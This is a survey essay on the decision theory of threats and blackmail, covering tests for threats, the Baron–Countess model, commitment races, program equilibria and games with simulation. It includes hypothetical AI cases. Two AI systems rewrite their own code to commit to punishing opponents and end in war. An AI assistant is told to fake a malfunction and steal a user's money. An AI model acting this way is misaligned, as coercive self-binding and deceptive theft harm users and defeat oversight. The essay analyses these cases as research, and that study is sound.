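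In *Coercion* (1987), a standard work on the subject, Alan Wertheimer argued that a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be, which often means that the other side would violate her rights. By this test, the seller isn't making a threat, since nobody has a right to buy her lamp for $80. Neither is the landlord, provided that the law allows him to evict people who don't pay, even if no other tenant is waiting.

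Blackmail is a hard case for this approach. A criminal has no right to stop others from telling the police, yet someone who demands money to keep quiet is blackmailing him. Kiener's encyclopedia entry, *Coercion*, explains that some philosophers cover such cases by adding that a proposal can also be illegitimate if it ties a lawful act to an unrelated demand. Threatening to report someone's crime unless he joins a clinical trial would then be wrong, although reporting the crime would not be. This addition gives the expected answer, but it requires a further judgement about which demands are related to which acts.

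Whether a strike counts as a threat depends on whether the workers have a right to stop work and what pay they are entitled to. Armstrong describes a company that wants to cut wages. The union says the default is the company's long-standing policy of decent pay, while the managers say the default is that the company makes a profit, which now requires lower pay. A commenter on Nesov's post described a firefighters' strike in which the city and the union each accuse the other of endangering the public.

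Even when people agree about rights, those rights don't determine whether refusing would prevent the demand. The slave owner would have beaten the slave anyway, so a policy of refusing the task would not have protected him, and a slave who followed FDT might well do the task. Workers may have every right to strike and still not do so if they expect the employer to refuse their demands. The moral test is suited to deciding who has wronged whom, but a target choosing a policy needs to know how the other side would respond to it.

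Scott Anderson's *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* calls accounts like Nozick's "coercee-focused" because they explain coercion by how the target's situation changes. The cost test and the test of the unresponsive target depend mainly on the threatener's reasons. That makes them more useful for deciding whether to refuse, but a threatener may be able to change or hide those reasons.

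### Disguised threats

A blackmailer might make herself enjoy publishing people's secrets. She would then lose nothing by carrying out the threat, and would publish even if she thought the target couldn't respond. The test of the unresponsive target would therefore treat her demand as an offer to give up a pleasure in return for money. The commenter who proposed the test noticed this weakness, which gives threateners an incentive to become sadistic.

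She could also leave the decision to someone else. The Baron's acolyte has no choice about the letters, and the Countess would gain nothing by arguing with him. A commenter on Samin's essay saw something similar in customer service staff who have no authority to negotiate and whose main job is to send people away with nothing. Armstrong mentions negotiators who say they personally bear no ill will but cannot control their army or president. Such a negotiator presents the harm as something that will happen by itself unless the other side helps him prevent it.

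Samin argued that a target should ignore a threatener's disguise. If the other player is a stone with "Threat" written on it, the target should respond as he would to any other threatener, or people will throw more stones at him. A critic replied that a driver should obviously swerve to avoid a boulder rolling towards her car, so threateners have a reason to make themselves look like boulders. Samin answered that the driver should swerve if the boulder came loose naturally, but not if someone sent it, or turned himself into it, because he expected drivers to swerve. In the same way, a blackmailer who made herself sadistic to collect money is still making a threat.

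This reply seems right in principle, since the harm still exists only because somebody expected targets to give in. But it doesn't settle how far back to look. On his way to sell the sandal, the Baron briefly thought of giving it away, and nobody would say that this makes his generous self the true one and his asking price a threat. In another of Armstrong's examples, a photographer charges an adulterous couple to suppress pictures of them. He didn't go looking for such couples, but photographers who work elsewhere change jobs because they can't make a living, so only those who work near places where people have affairs remain. No one planned the harm. It would probably disappear if couples stopped paying, but a single couple's refusal would have little effect.

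The target may also be unable to find out the history. Reading an agent's source code could show what it wants now without showing who gave it those preferences, or why. An agent with something to hide could destroy the records, and an honest agent may not have kept any. The target can check who profits from the demand, and whether the other agent had the same preferences before it could gain from them, but neither check gives him certainty.

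How sure someone must be that a demand is a disguised threat before refusing it depends on what he would lose by paying and by refusing. Suppose some of the demands a payer would receive are genuine, meaning they would come whatever his policy was, and the rest come from disguised threateners who can predict him perfectly. If his policy is to refuse, he gets only the genuine demands. By the earlier comparison of policies, refusing is better only if genuine demands make up less than c/L of those a payer would receive, where c is his loss from paying and L is his loss from the harm. When the demand is a thousandth of the harm, he should refuse only if he is more than 99.9 percent sure that it is a disguised threat. A tenant who owes $1,000 and would lose $10,000 through eviction needs to be more than 90 percent sure.

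A disguise therefore doesn't have to be very convincing if the demand is small. It becomes less useful as more threateners adopt it, because genuine demands then make up a smaller share of the total. But disguised threats would have to outnumber genuine demands by 999 to one before refusing a demand of this size became the better policy.

### Where the tests agree

The four cases come out as follows if the target knows the other side's real preferences and their history:

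| Case | Would the harm cost the threatener? | Would she drop it for an unresponsive target? | Does it leave the target worse off than he ought to be? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail, costly to carry out | Yes | Yes | Disputed if publication is lawful |
| Blackmail, free to carry out | No | Yes | Disputed if publication is lawful |
| Lawful eviction, new tenant waiting | No | No | No |
| Lawful eviction, no new tenant | Yes | Yes | No |
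| Strike | Yes | Yes | Depends on the right to strike |
| Final price, the lowest the seller would accept | No | No | No |
| Final price, higher than she would accept | Depends on the baseline | Depends on the kind of buyer | No |

A "yes" means the demand is a threat under that test. Under all three tests, a landlord with another tenant waiting is not making a threat, and neither is a seller who names the lowest price she would accept. Blackmail is a threat under all three if publication would hurt the blackmailer and violate the target's rights. When publication is lawful, blackmail is still a threat under the test of the unresponsive target. That test is probably the best of the three for choosing a policy, because it shows whether the harm depends on an expectation that people will give in.

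Whether strikes and hard bargaining count as threats remains disputed, and more information about the other side's preferences would not always settle the question. Each side in a wage dispute can sincerely treat its own proposal as the default and the other's as a threat. If both have a policy of refusing threats, both will hold out.

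## Whether an agent that predicts its target would make threats

A blackmailer who knows that her target will refuse has nothing to gain by threatening him, so one who predicts people well will rarely threaten someone who would refuse. Yudkowsky concludes that a rational agent has no use for the ability to give in to threats. His critics answer that a blackmailer can use much the same reasoning to conclude that she has no use for the ability to back down when she predicts a refusal.

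### The comparison with a rock

Yudkowsky's version of the argument, which *Game theory of “Nuclear Prisoner’s Dilemma”* (2025) quotes at length, compares an agent with a rock. Nobody has a reason to threaten a rock, because it will do the same thing whatever anyone says. Behaving like a rock is simple and takes few resources, so an agent that finds itself doing worse than a rock should copy one. Rocks miss out on trade, so an agent gains from being able to accept offers that leave both sides better off, but it gains nothing from being able to respond to threats. Yudkowsky allows one exception, for an opponent who wants to punish a particular way of making decisions and is willing to take a loss to do so.

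His example, the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma, adds a third option, Nuke, to the Prisoner's Dilemma. If either player presses it, both lose 100. Otherwise, with typical payoffs, the players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The players are programs that can read each other's code.

Against a naive opponent, a program could adopt the policy of defecting if the opponent cooperates and pressing Nuke otherwise. The opponent would rather get 0 than lose 100, so it cooperates, and the threatening program gets 5. Against a rock that always defects, the same policy turns a payoff of 1 into a loss of 100. A program would adopt the policy only if it expected the opponent to respond by cooperating, so an opponent that doesn't respond that way never faces the threat. Such an opponent should still be able to move from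 mutual defection to mutual cooperation, which is worth 2 points to each side. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* has a similar example of an organisation that runs on public source code, so that anyone can see it will never give in.

All of this assumes that the threatener adapts to the target. But if a target can profit from not adapting to its opponent, perhaps a threatener can too. A program might press Nuke whenever its opponent fails to cooperate, regardless of what sort of opponent it is. The opponent then has to choose between 0 and −100, and refusing to cooperate only gets it the −100.

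The stubbornness that protects a target from threats can also lead an agent to make rather extortionate demands. The kind of proof search that leads an agent to refuse in Retro Blackmail also leads Yudkowsky's responder in the Ultimatum game to hold out for $9 against a proposer who follows CDT.

### The Baron's four tactics

Armstrong's *The Blackmail Equation* (2010) gives a precise account of how one side can make the other adapt. He based it on a model that Yudkowsky had presented at a workshop. A Baron and a Countess have had an affair, and the Baron is considering whether to demand money for keeping quiet about it. Their payoffs are as follows, with the Baron's first:

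| | Countess pays | Countess doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| Baron reveals the affair | −90, −110 | −100, −100 |
| Baron keeps silent | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |

Revealing the affair leaves the Countess and the Baron each 100 worse off, and paying transfers 10 from her to him. The Baron chooses among four tactics, each of which specifies what he will do if she pays and if she doesn't. For each tactic, he assumes that she already knows it and will make her best reply.

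| Tactic | If she pays | If she doesn't | Her best reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-blackmail | Reveal | Keep silent | Don't pay | 0, 0 |
| Blabbermouth | Reveal | Reveal | Don't pay | −100, −100 |
| Not-a-word | Keep silent | Keep silent | Don't pay | 0, 0 |
| Blackmail | Keep silent | Reveal | Pay | 10, −10 |

The Baron chooses blackmail because it gives him the best outcome, and his target pays. The scandal would ruin him too, but he isn't deterred because he doesn't expect to cause it. Armstrong jokes that the Baron could just as well promise to burn down his own palace and boil himself in tar.

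Yudkowsky calls the Baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage". The Baron treats the Countess's reply as dependent on his tactic, while she treats his tactic as fixed, and he knows that she does. Two agents cannot hold this position over each other, because each would treat the other's choice as variable, so neither could correctly believe that the other treated his own as fixed.

The term is slightly misleading, since the Countess knows exactly what the Baron will do. Armstrong wrote simple programs for both characters, and hers runs the Baron's code until it finds his tactic. One commenter pointed out that the Baron's advantage is therefore instrumental rather than epistemic. The Countess loses because her program waits for his tactic, takes it as given and only then looks for the best reply.

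Another commenter, evidently Yudkowsky, stressed that the model shows only that a Countess with a certain design is open to blackmail, not that every Baron has this power over every Countess. He thought the most likely solution was to "respond to offers, not to threats". The payoffs give this some support. If the Baron made the same calculation about a Countess who never pays, he would get −100 from blackmail and 0 from silence, so he would leave her alone.

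The Countess's brother, the Archduke, could also protect her by announcing that he will shoot the Baron if the Baron blackmails her or reveals the affair. This works if the Baron takes the Archduke's policy as given. The Archduke then has the same advantage over the Baron that the Baron had over the Countess.

### Fixed and responsive policies

Armstrong's Countess can only adapt. Suppose instead that each character can have either a fixed policy, which ignores what the other's policy is, or a responsive one, which adjusts to it. A fixed Baron blackmails everyone, and a fixed Countess never pays. A responsive Baron leaves alone anyone who has firmly decided to refuse, and a responsive Countess pays anyone who has firmly decided to blackmail her. With the same payoffs, the four combinations are:

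| | Countess fixed (never pays) | Countess responsive |
|---|---|---|
| Baron fixed (always blackmails) | −100, −100 | 10, −10 |
| Baron responsive | 0, 0 | 0, 0 (disputed) |

The no-threat argument describes the bottom left cell, where the Baron sees that the Countess won't pay and gives up. *The Blackmail Equation* describes the top right cell. In the top left cell, neither takes the other into account, and both lose 100.

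The bottom right cell assumes that no blackmail takes place if the blackmailer and the target each wait to see what the other has decided. This isn't obvious. In Mechanical Blackmail, the blackmailer adapts to her targets by threatening only people who would pay. Carl, the causal decision theorist, adapts to her and loses his money. If that case belongs in the bottom right cell, the cell should contain (10, −10).

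The choice of payoffs for this cell determines which side gains by fixing a policy. With (0, 0) in the cell, the Countess never does worse by being responsive. She loses 10 instead of 100 to a fixed Baron, and loses nothing to a responsive one whether or not she is responsive herself. If she is therefore responsive, the Baron gains 10 by fixing his policy. With (10, −10) in the cell, the Baron never does worse by being responsive. He collects 10 from a Countess who would pay and avoids losing 100 to one who wouldn't. If he is therefore responsive, she saves 10 by fixing her policy. Two people who accept every other figure in the table could therefore still disagree about whether the Baron will make a threat, because they disagree about what happens when neither side has committed itself.

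### How many refusers it takes

A Baron with a fixed policy doesn't need every target to pay. Suppose he threatens everybody, and a share r of his targets never pay. On average, he gets

10(1 − r) − 100r = 10 − 110r

from each target. This is positive only if r is below 1/11, or about 9.1 percent. If one target in 20 refuses, he averages 4.5, but if one in five refuses, he loses 12. Threats therefore stop paying once more than one target in 11 is a fixed refuser. With the sums in Mechanical Blackmail, slightly more than one refuser in 1,001 is enough. (A single target who gives in by lottery has to refuse with the same frequency.)

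So a small minority of refusers can protect everybody, but while the Baron is threatening everyone, a refuser loses 100 and a responsive target loses only 10. Once he stops, neither loses anything. Whatever the other targets do, each one is therefore at least as well off being responsive, unless her own refusal would push the share of refusers past the limit. If they all reason this way, nobody refuses, and the Baron threatens them all.

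In a town with 110 targets, the Baron would break even if ten refused, because he would gain 1,000 from those who paid and lose 1,000 on those who refused. An eleventh refuser would make his policy unprofitable. If he then dropped it, she would save 100 for each of the other ten refusers, 10 for each of the 99 people who would have paid, and 10 for herself. But the first person to refuse loses 90 more than she would have by paying, and a target can't easily tell whether she is the first refuser or the eleventh.

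The no-threat argument avoids this difficulty by assuming that the threatener considers each target separately, so refusing protects a target whatever the others do. The argument also requires the threatener to act on his predictions. For the target, a Baron who predicts each target perfectly but has resolved to ignore his predictions is no different from one who cannot predict at all.

### Commitment races

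If each side would gain by fixing its policy first, each has a reason to hurry. A commenter on *The Blackmail Equation* imagined the Countess committing to publish the whole story if the Baron ever blackmails her. The Baron then commits to blackmailing her regardless, and they keep countering each other's commitments until one gives way or they make each other miserable.

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo calls this problem a commitment race. He argues that agents who care only about the consequences of their choices are bullies, because they threaten anybody who might give in, and cowards, because they give in to anybody who has already committed to a threat, however unfairly that person has behaved. Such an agent wants others to learn of its commitments before it learns of theirs.

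Kokotajlo's main worry is that agents will commit too early and choose the wrong commitments. In one of his examples, two AI systems think briefly about game theory, and each alters itself so that it will severely punish anyone who bullies it. But one counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. (Both are standard formulas for dividing the gains from an agreement.) When the systems meet years later, neither can back out of a war.

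Kokotajlo argues that intelligent systems might not avoid this. They would all benefit if everyone thought for longer, but each has a reason to commit before the others do, when it still knows very little. Being bad at commitment partly protects people. When a friend of his was a toddler, she used to tell her parents that she would hold her breath until they gave her candy, but fortunately she couldn't bind herself to do it. An AI system might be able to bind itself just by changing its own code.

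Yudkowsky replied that such races happen only between agents who behave foolishly toward a committed opponent. He would respond to an unfair demand with his usual lottery, which makes the demand unprofitable however early the other player commits to it. He had invented an earlier decision theory because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents would have to defect against each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and he recommended the same doubt here. He was especially suspicious of any argument in which the agent with less computing power ends up with most of the money.

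This works against an opponent who considers how Yudkowsky will respond before she makes her demand. It doesn't stop one who never considers his response, and then both will sometimes get nothing. Kokotajlo agreed with most of it, but wasn't confident that real AI systems would reason so well, since in the usual textbook accounts a rational agent makes the best reply to whatever others are doing. Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and was less sure that it has a good solution even in theory. Yudkowsky conceded that he didn't know how to resolve the underlying difficulty, and had only been describing what a solution should look like.

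The comparison with the Prisoner's Dilemma is also weaker than it looks. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni distinguishes collective action problems from bargaining problems. Both prisoners prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so they only need a reliable way to achieve it, and more capable agents will probably be better at finding one. The Baron and the Countess, however, want different outcomes. Greater ability might help them agree, but it might also help each outmanoeuvre the other.

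### What it means to go first

In an ordinary game of Chicken, the driver who throws out his steering wheel first wins because the other driver sees him do it. With predictors, it is less clear what "first" means. One commenter on *The Blackmail Equation* wrote that whoever commits first wins. Another replied that there is no such thing as committing first, because an agent's source code already determines how it will respond to everything, so it never becomes committed at any particular moment.

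They came closer to agreeing when they considered a predictor who had tossed a coin a thousand years ago and only now came to collect on a bet. One of them said that what mattered to him was when he learned of the bet, not when the coin was tossed. On this view, going first means that the other side learns of one's commitment before making its own. Kokotajlo likewise says that he isn't talking about clock time. Each agent learns about the others in some order and makes its own choices along the way.

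"First" refers to the order of reasoning, which can differ from the order in time. The Baron goes first if the Countess's policy depends on his and his doesn't depend on hers. A blackmailer might settle on her policy long before her target is born, but if the policy is to threaten only people who would pay, the target still goes first. Clock time matters mainly because it limits what each side can observe. In Retro Blackmail, the researcher has the agent's code before the agent decides whether to rewrite itself, but his forecast depends on that decision, so the agent goes first if it recognises this.

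An agent can also learn about its opponent just by thinking. When it reasons about what the opponent would probably do, it has already begun to let its own choice depend on the answer. It might therefore be tempted to stop thinking and commit itself, to avoid discovering that the opponent is determined to fight.

### Does updatelessness help?

Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) argues that UDT does not remove this temptation, even though an updateless agent cannot spoil her position by learning too much. If she lets her choice depend on what her opponent does, she can avoid a crash when the opponent is committed to driving straight on, but an opponent who foresees this will commit to doing so. If she doesn't let her choice depend on it, the opponent cannot exploit her, but she cannot avoid the crash either.

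Yudkowsky replied that Soto had misdescribed updatelessness. An updateless agent never has to refuse information, because she responds to it in whatever way her earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said he had exaggerated in describing such agents as scared of information. His point was that the earlier self still has to decide, based on her beliefs at the time, which information should affect which choices, so two updateless agents with different beliefs may choose policies that clash.

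A commenter described the problem using the game of Chicken, where Hawk is the aggressive move and Dove is the yielding one. If my opponent will yield to a player who always plays Hawk, I should become one. So I must not yield to such players myself, or my opponents will become them. But if I play Hawk against them, I have become one of them and we both get the worst outcome, so neither of the two available moves can be right.

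DiGiovanni reaches a similar conclusion. If both agents refuse to let their demands depend on each other's, they are again playing Chicken with simultaneous moves. Each will drive straight if it is confident enough that the other will swerve, and they may not start with the same beliefs.

The example of the Baron and the Countess shows how confident each side must be to fix its policy. If the Baron fixes his, he gains 10 if the Countess adapts and loses 100 if she doesn't, so he should fix it only if he is more than 91 percent sure that she will adapt. If the Countess commits to refusing, she loses nothing if the Baron adapts and 100 if he doesn't. If she is ready to pay, she loses 10, assuming that he then threatens her. She should therefore refuse only if she is more than 90 percent sure that he will adapt. The two sides need almost the same degree of confidence, and if both have it, both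 lose 100. In Mechanical Blackmail, both thresholds are about 99.9 percent.

DiGiovanni thinks the policy of making fair demands and resisting unfair ones would solve the problem only if nearly all capable agents adopted it or if an agent's opponents adapted to it. Nearly all capable agents might adopt it, perhaps because they reason so similarly that each one's choice settles what the others do. He doubts this, because agents who accept the same decision theory can still differ in how they model a problem or in what they count as evidence about each other. An agent can also hardly be certain that its opponents will adapt to its policy, because it has deliberately avoided adapting to theirs and they might do the same. DiGiovanni expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflicts, but he objects to the claim that decision theory has already shown why.

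Soto thinks superintelligent agents may not be able to solve this problem just by becoming more intelligent. As a machine gets better at Go, it beats humans more easily because they stay the same, but it gains no advantage over a copy of itself, which improves too. Coordinating with other superintelligences may be more like playing against a copy, since each improvement also gives the agents new ways to trick each other out of a slightly larger share. The improvements might still help cooperation more than trickery, but that would need a separate argument.

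### A rock with $9 painted on it

The comparison with a rock can also be used against the agents it was meant to defend. *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* describes a symmetrical version of the Ultimatum game, in which two players each name a whole number of dollars. If the numbers add up to $10 or less, both players get what they asked for, and otherwise they get nothing. One player follows LDT, and the other is a rock with "$9" painted on it. The LDT agent can get $1 or nothing, so it asks for $1, and the rock gets $9. The rock does better against the LDT agent than an identical LDT agent could, since two identical agents could average at most $5 each.

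An LDT agent gives in to a natural rock that demands $9, but a player cannot exploit this by imitating the rock or building a robot that always asks for $9. The LDT agent will notice why the demand exists and refuse it.

The example generalises to any agent, so no way of making decisions does best in every game. If an agent always accepts $1 from the rock, the rock does better against that agent than a copy of the agent would. If the agent sometimes refuses, a simpler player who always asked for $1 would do better against the rock.

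Critics replied that this is an unfair problem in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense, because the LDT opponent treats two players who make the same demand differently, depending on how they came to make it. They also pointed out that a rock has no use for $9. If somebody painted the number and will collect the money, the LDT agent is playing against that person and should respond accordingly.

This seems a reasonable defence of LDT, but it weakens the no-threat argument. The LDT agent gives way to natural rocks and punishes players who have turned themselves into rocks for profit. A threatener could adopt the same rule, sparing targets who are incapable of responding to threats and punishing those who made themselves incapable in order to escape them. *Game theory of “Nuclear Prisoner’s Dilemma”* ends with a threatener of roughly this kind, who goes further and nukes even the rock that always defects.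 He does this to show his other victims that becoming a rock won't save them, not to change the rock's behaviour.

A defender can answer that the cases differ because the threatener is threatening and the LDT agent is only resisting. That may well be true, but it relies on the distinction between threats and other demands, which the two sides may draw differently. Neither side could discover this difference between the cases just by noticing that the other is stubborn.

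### What might favour one side

If the positions of threatener and target were symmetrical, there would be no general answer to whether predictors make threats. Three differences between them might break the symmetry: how easily each side can cooperate, how much each side loses when a threat fails, and who can learn whose policy.

Targets have a common interest in deterring threats. If they could agree that a little over a tenth of them will always refuse, and compensate those who suffer for refusing, a Baron who threatened everyone would lose money. Targets who follow FDT might deter threats without an agreement. If they knew that they all reasoned alike, each would see that if she refused, the others would too.

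But a threatener with many victims has a reason to make examples of those who refuse. With the payoffs given earlier for the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma, he gains 4 from each opponent who submits, compared with mutual defection, and loses 101 by nuking a rock instead of defecting against it. Nuking every rock is worthwhile if he has at least 26 submissive opponents for each one. He then comes out ahead, whereas Yudkowsky's exception for opponents who accept losses to punish certain kinds of agent was meant for behaviour that leaves the punisher worse off, even though it seems to cover this case.

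A single threatener with many victims also keeps all the benefits of making an example of one of them, while a victim who refuses to give in mostly benefits strangers. The advantage should reverse when one large target faces many small threateners, because none of them wants to take on the burden of punishing her for the sake of the rest.

The cost of a failed threat can also discourage or encourage threats, depending on whether it falls mostly on the threatener or the target. In Counterfactual Blackmail, if the virus would cost each side exactly $150 million, the researcher should make the threat only if he is more than 60 percent sure that the agent will adapt to him. The agent should refuse if it is more than 33 percent sure that he will adapt to it. This gives the target a considerable advantage. But suppose a blackmailer demands $1,000, and publishing would cost her $10 and her target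 $1,000,000. She should threaten him if she is more than 1 percent sure that he will adapt, but he should refuse only if he is more than 99.9 percent sure that she will.

DiGiovanni gives an example in which one side would object to making conflict less destructive. An AI system called Friendly, which shares human values, has to bargain with one called Clippy, which doesn't. They could agree on a procedure that replaces open conflict with a series of gradually worse compromises. Clippy expects Friendly to back down if the alternative is open conflict. With the procedure in place, Friendly would have less to fear and might demand more, so Clippy rejects it. Friendly could promise not to raise its demands, but Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have demanded without the procedure, which is hard.

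The threatener and the target still differ in who can learn whose policy. To predict a target, a threatener has to find out how he would respond, which puts her in a good position to adapt. If she learns that he will refuse, threatening him means knowingly taking a loss. This is the best reason to expect few threats from good predictors. She can keep his policy from influencing hers only by fixing hers before she looks at his, based on a guess about how many targets will give in. If she guesses wrong, she takes a loss every time she meets a refuser.

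On the other hand, a threatener can easily make her plans known by stating them in the threat, while a target usually has to rely on the threatener to find out his policy in advance. But the target can't tell from the threat whether she threatens everybody or only people she expects to pay, which is what he most needs to know. She would send the same threat in either case. He could find out only by learning how she treats people who are known to refuse.

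## What game theory shows about agents that read or simulate each other

The Baron and the Countess each gain by fixing a policy before learning the other's. Game theorists have also studied what happens if neither goes first and each policy can respond to the other. In a program game, each player submits a computer program that receives the other players' programs as input and picks an action. The players all submit at the same time and can't change their programs afterwards. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player could do better by submitting a different program while the others kept theirs.

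The usual example is a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Without programs, both players defect. In the program game, both can submit CliqueBot, a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. If mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points and mutual defection gives each 1, a player who switched from CliqueBot to a program that always defects would lose 2 points, because the other player's CliqueBot would defect too.

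### The folk theorem

In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz proved a general result about such games, known as a folk theorem. Each player has a guaranteed minimum, which is the lowest payoff the others can force on her if she knows their strategies and replies as well as she can. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, restate the theorem. A combination of payoffs can result from a program equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions:

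- the players could produce it by some choice of actions, including independent random ones;
- it gives each player at least her guaranteed minimum.

The theorem also needs some limits on the programs, to make sure that they finish running.

One can prove that such an outcome can be an equilibrium by writing a program for each player that does its part if the other programs are exactly the expected ones. If another player submits anything else, the program punishes that player by holding her to her minimum, so nobody can gain by switching.

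In 2010, Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet proved a similar theorem for conditional commitments that need not be computer programs. Such commitments can fail to produce any outcome. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (Bastianello and Ismail, 2021) gives the example of two people planning a holiday. One will go only if the other goes, and the other will go only if the first stays at home. Bastianello and Ismail treat this as a disagreement and give both players the worst payoff in the game. They prove a folk theorem for two players who don't randomise. With four or more players, every outcome becomes an equilibrium, however bad, because the players can arrange their commitments so that anyone who changes her commitment causes a disagreement.

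### Two equilibria for the Baron and the Countess

The Baron can guarantee himself 0 by keeping silent, and the Countess can hold him to 0 by not paying. She can guarantee herself −100 by not paying, and he can hold her to −100 by revealing the affair. The minima are therefore 0 for him and −100 for her, and two of the four outcomes satisfy both:

| Outcome | Baron | Countess | Possible in a program equilibrium? |
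|---|---|---|---|
| He keeps silent, she pays | 10 | −10 | Yes |
| He keeps silent, she doesn't pay | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| He reveals, she pays | −90 | −110 | No |
| He reveals, she doesn't pay | −100 | −100 | No |

In the blackmail equilibrium, the Baron's program reveals the affair unless the Countess has submitted one particular program. She submits that program, which pays only if he has submitted this blackmailing program. Neither can gain by switching alone, since she would get −100 or less instead of −10, and he would get at most 0 instead of 10. In the peaceful equilibrium, his program always keeps silent and hers never pays, and again neither can gain by switching.

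If the Baron and the Countess choose their actions at the same time, the peaceful outcome is the only equilibrium, because the Baron always does better by keeping silent and the Countess by not paying. Letting them read each other's programs adds the blackmail equilibrium. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) makes the general point that transparency can add equilibria that are much worse for some or all of the players than those of the original game.

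Some equilibria are even worse for the Countess than paying for the Baron's silence. Suppose she always pays and the Baron still reveals the affair one time in ten. She then averages −20 and he averages 0. These averages still meet both players' minima, so some pair of programs makes this outcome an equilibrium.

The folk theorem shows that each player's program can be a best reply to the other's, but it doesn't predict which equilibrium the players will reach. A Countess who never pays and a Baron who stays silent are in equilibrium, but so are a Countess who pays and a Baron who blackmails her. *Factors of extortion scenarios* had informally reached a similar conclusion, finding no obvious solution even if both sides can simulate each other perfectly.

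### Programs that run each other

CliqueBot's equilibrium is fragile. If two people write slightly different versions of it, the programs don't match, so both defect. The blackmail equilibrium above has the same weakness. If the Countess submitted a program that behaved exactly as the Baron expected but contained one extra comment, she would pay him and he would still reveal the affair.

One remedy is a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Such a program treats differently written opponents alike if they behave alike, but the proof may be impossible if the opponent is a large neural network. Another remedy is to simulate the opponent, but two programs that simply simulated each other would never finish. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that cooperates outright with a small probability, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what it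 does. When two such programs meet, both cooperate, and if the probability is 5 percent, the chain of simulations ends after 20 programs on average.

This doesn't work well with three players. If each program simulates the other two 95 percent of the time, every simulation starts 1.9 more on average, and the number of simulations keeps growing. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs a shared sequence of random numbers, which determines how many levels of simulation they run. Each simulated program receives a shortened sequence, so it starts fewer levels. The programs in effect simulate a repeated game, and they can punish a player for what it did in earlier simulated rounds.

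With the shared sequence, Cooper and colleagues recover almost the whole folk theorem. Their programs can reach any feasible outcome that gives each player strictly more than her minimum. Without the shared sequence, simulation-based programs cannot in general reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem allows, but they can if each player's action adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoffs, whatever the others do.

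The Baron and the Countess play a game of this kind, because revealing the affair always lowers each one's payoff by 100 and paying always moves 10 from her to him. Successful blackmail also gives both of them strictly more than their minima. It can therefore be an equilibrium even between programs that respond only to each other's behaviour, so it doesn't require comparing code, which is brittle.

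Much less transparency is enough for a folk theorem. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, each agent sees only a number that measures how different the two agents' policies are. For any outcome that gives both players at least their minima, some measure of difference makes it an equilibrium. With more natural measures, in symmetric games where the actions have separate effects on the payoffs, the best equilibrium is unique and treats both players equally. The uniqueness result doesn't apply to the Countess's case, because blackmailer and target aren't in symmetric positions.

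### When one side can pay to simulate the other

A blackmailer may be able to predict a target who cannot predict her. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which only one player can simulate the other, and has to pay to do so. In its main example, Alice has $100,000 and is deciding whether to let an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage it. If the assistant is honest, it earns $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split evenly. But Bobble may have told it to fake a malfunction and steal the whole $150,000. Alice can't check, so she keeps her money in the bank and neither side gains.

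Bobble then shares some of the assistant's source code, so Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate it and find out whether it would steal. In one equilibrium of the new game, Alice simulates the assistant five times in six and otherwise trusts it blindly, while Bobble cheats 7 percent of the time. Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000. If she simulated less often, Bobble would always cheat, and if Bobble never cheated, she would stop paying for simulations. The equilibrium in which she walks away still exists.

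If simulation were cheaper, Bobble would steal less often, but Alice would simulate at the same rate. At $1,000 per simulation, for example, Bobble would steal 1 percent of the time. Alice's rate wouldn't change because she simulates just often enough to make honesty and theft equally profitable for Bobble, and that rate depends only on Bobble's payoffs.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation can help both players in any game where lack of trust is the only obstacle to cooperation. In such a game, the simulated player has some commitment that she would choose to make and that would leave both players better off than in any equilibrium without simulation. Leaving aside certain ties between payoffs, if simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount, there is a new equilibrium that is better for both players than every old one.

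Simulation can also harm both players. In another of their games, a man invites a woman to join his startup, which would earn them 100 each. She would keep her share in an account with a four-letter password. If he guesses the password, he ends up with 200 and she with −10, but if he guesses wrong, he goes to jail and gets −999. There are 456,976 possible passwords, so he doesn't try, and she joins. But if he can easily simulate her choice of password, he will steal the money. She foresees this and refuses to join, so neither earns the 100. A blackmailer could presumably also use simulation to uncover secrets.

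It can even hurt the player who does the simulating. Consider this game, with Row's payoffs first:

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If Row and Column choose at the same time, Column plays left, which is better for her whatever Row does. Row therefore plays down and gets 2. But if Column is sure that Row will simulate her first, she plays right. Row's best reply is then up, which gives him 1 and her 2. He gets a point less because he can see what she will do and adapts to it.

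Research on games with simulation supports the argument that good predictors make few threats. In games such as Chicken, one equilibrium usually favours the simulator and another favours the other player. Kovařík and colleagues find that if somebody paid the simulator to simulate, only the second would remain. A driver who always simulates her opponent and then does what is best for herself will end up swerving. By the same reasoning, a blackmailer who always simulates her target will leave him alone if he has a policy of refusing.

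But this result assumes that the simulator always makes the best reply to what she learns. Kovařík and colleagues assume this to rule out threats that a player would not want to carry out, and they acknowledge that it limits the scope of their results. Their model does not cover a Baron who has resolved to reveal the affair whatever he learns about the Countess.

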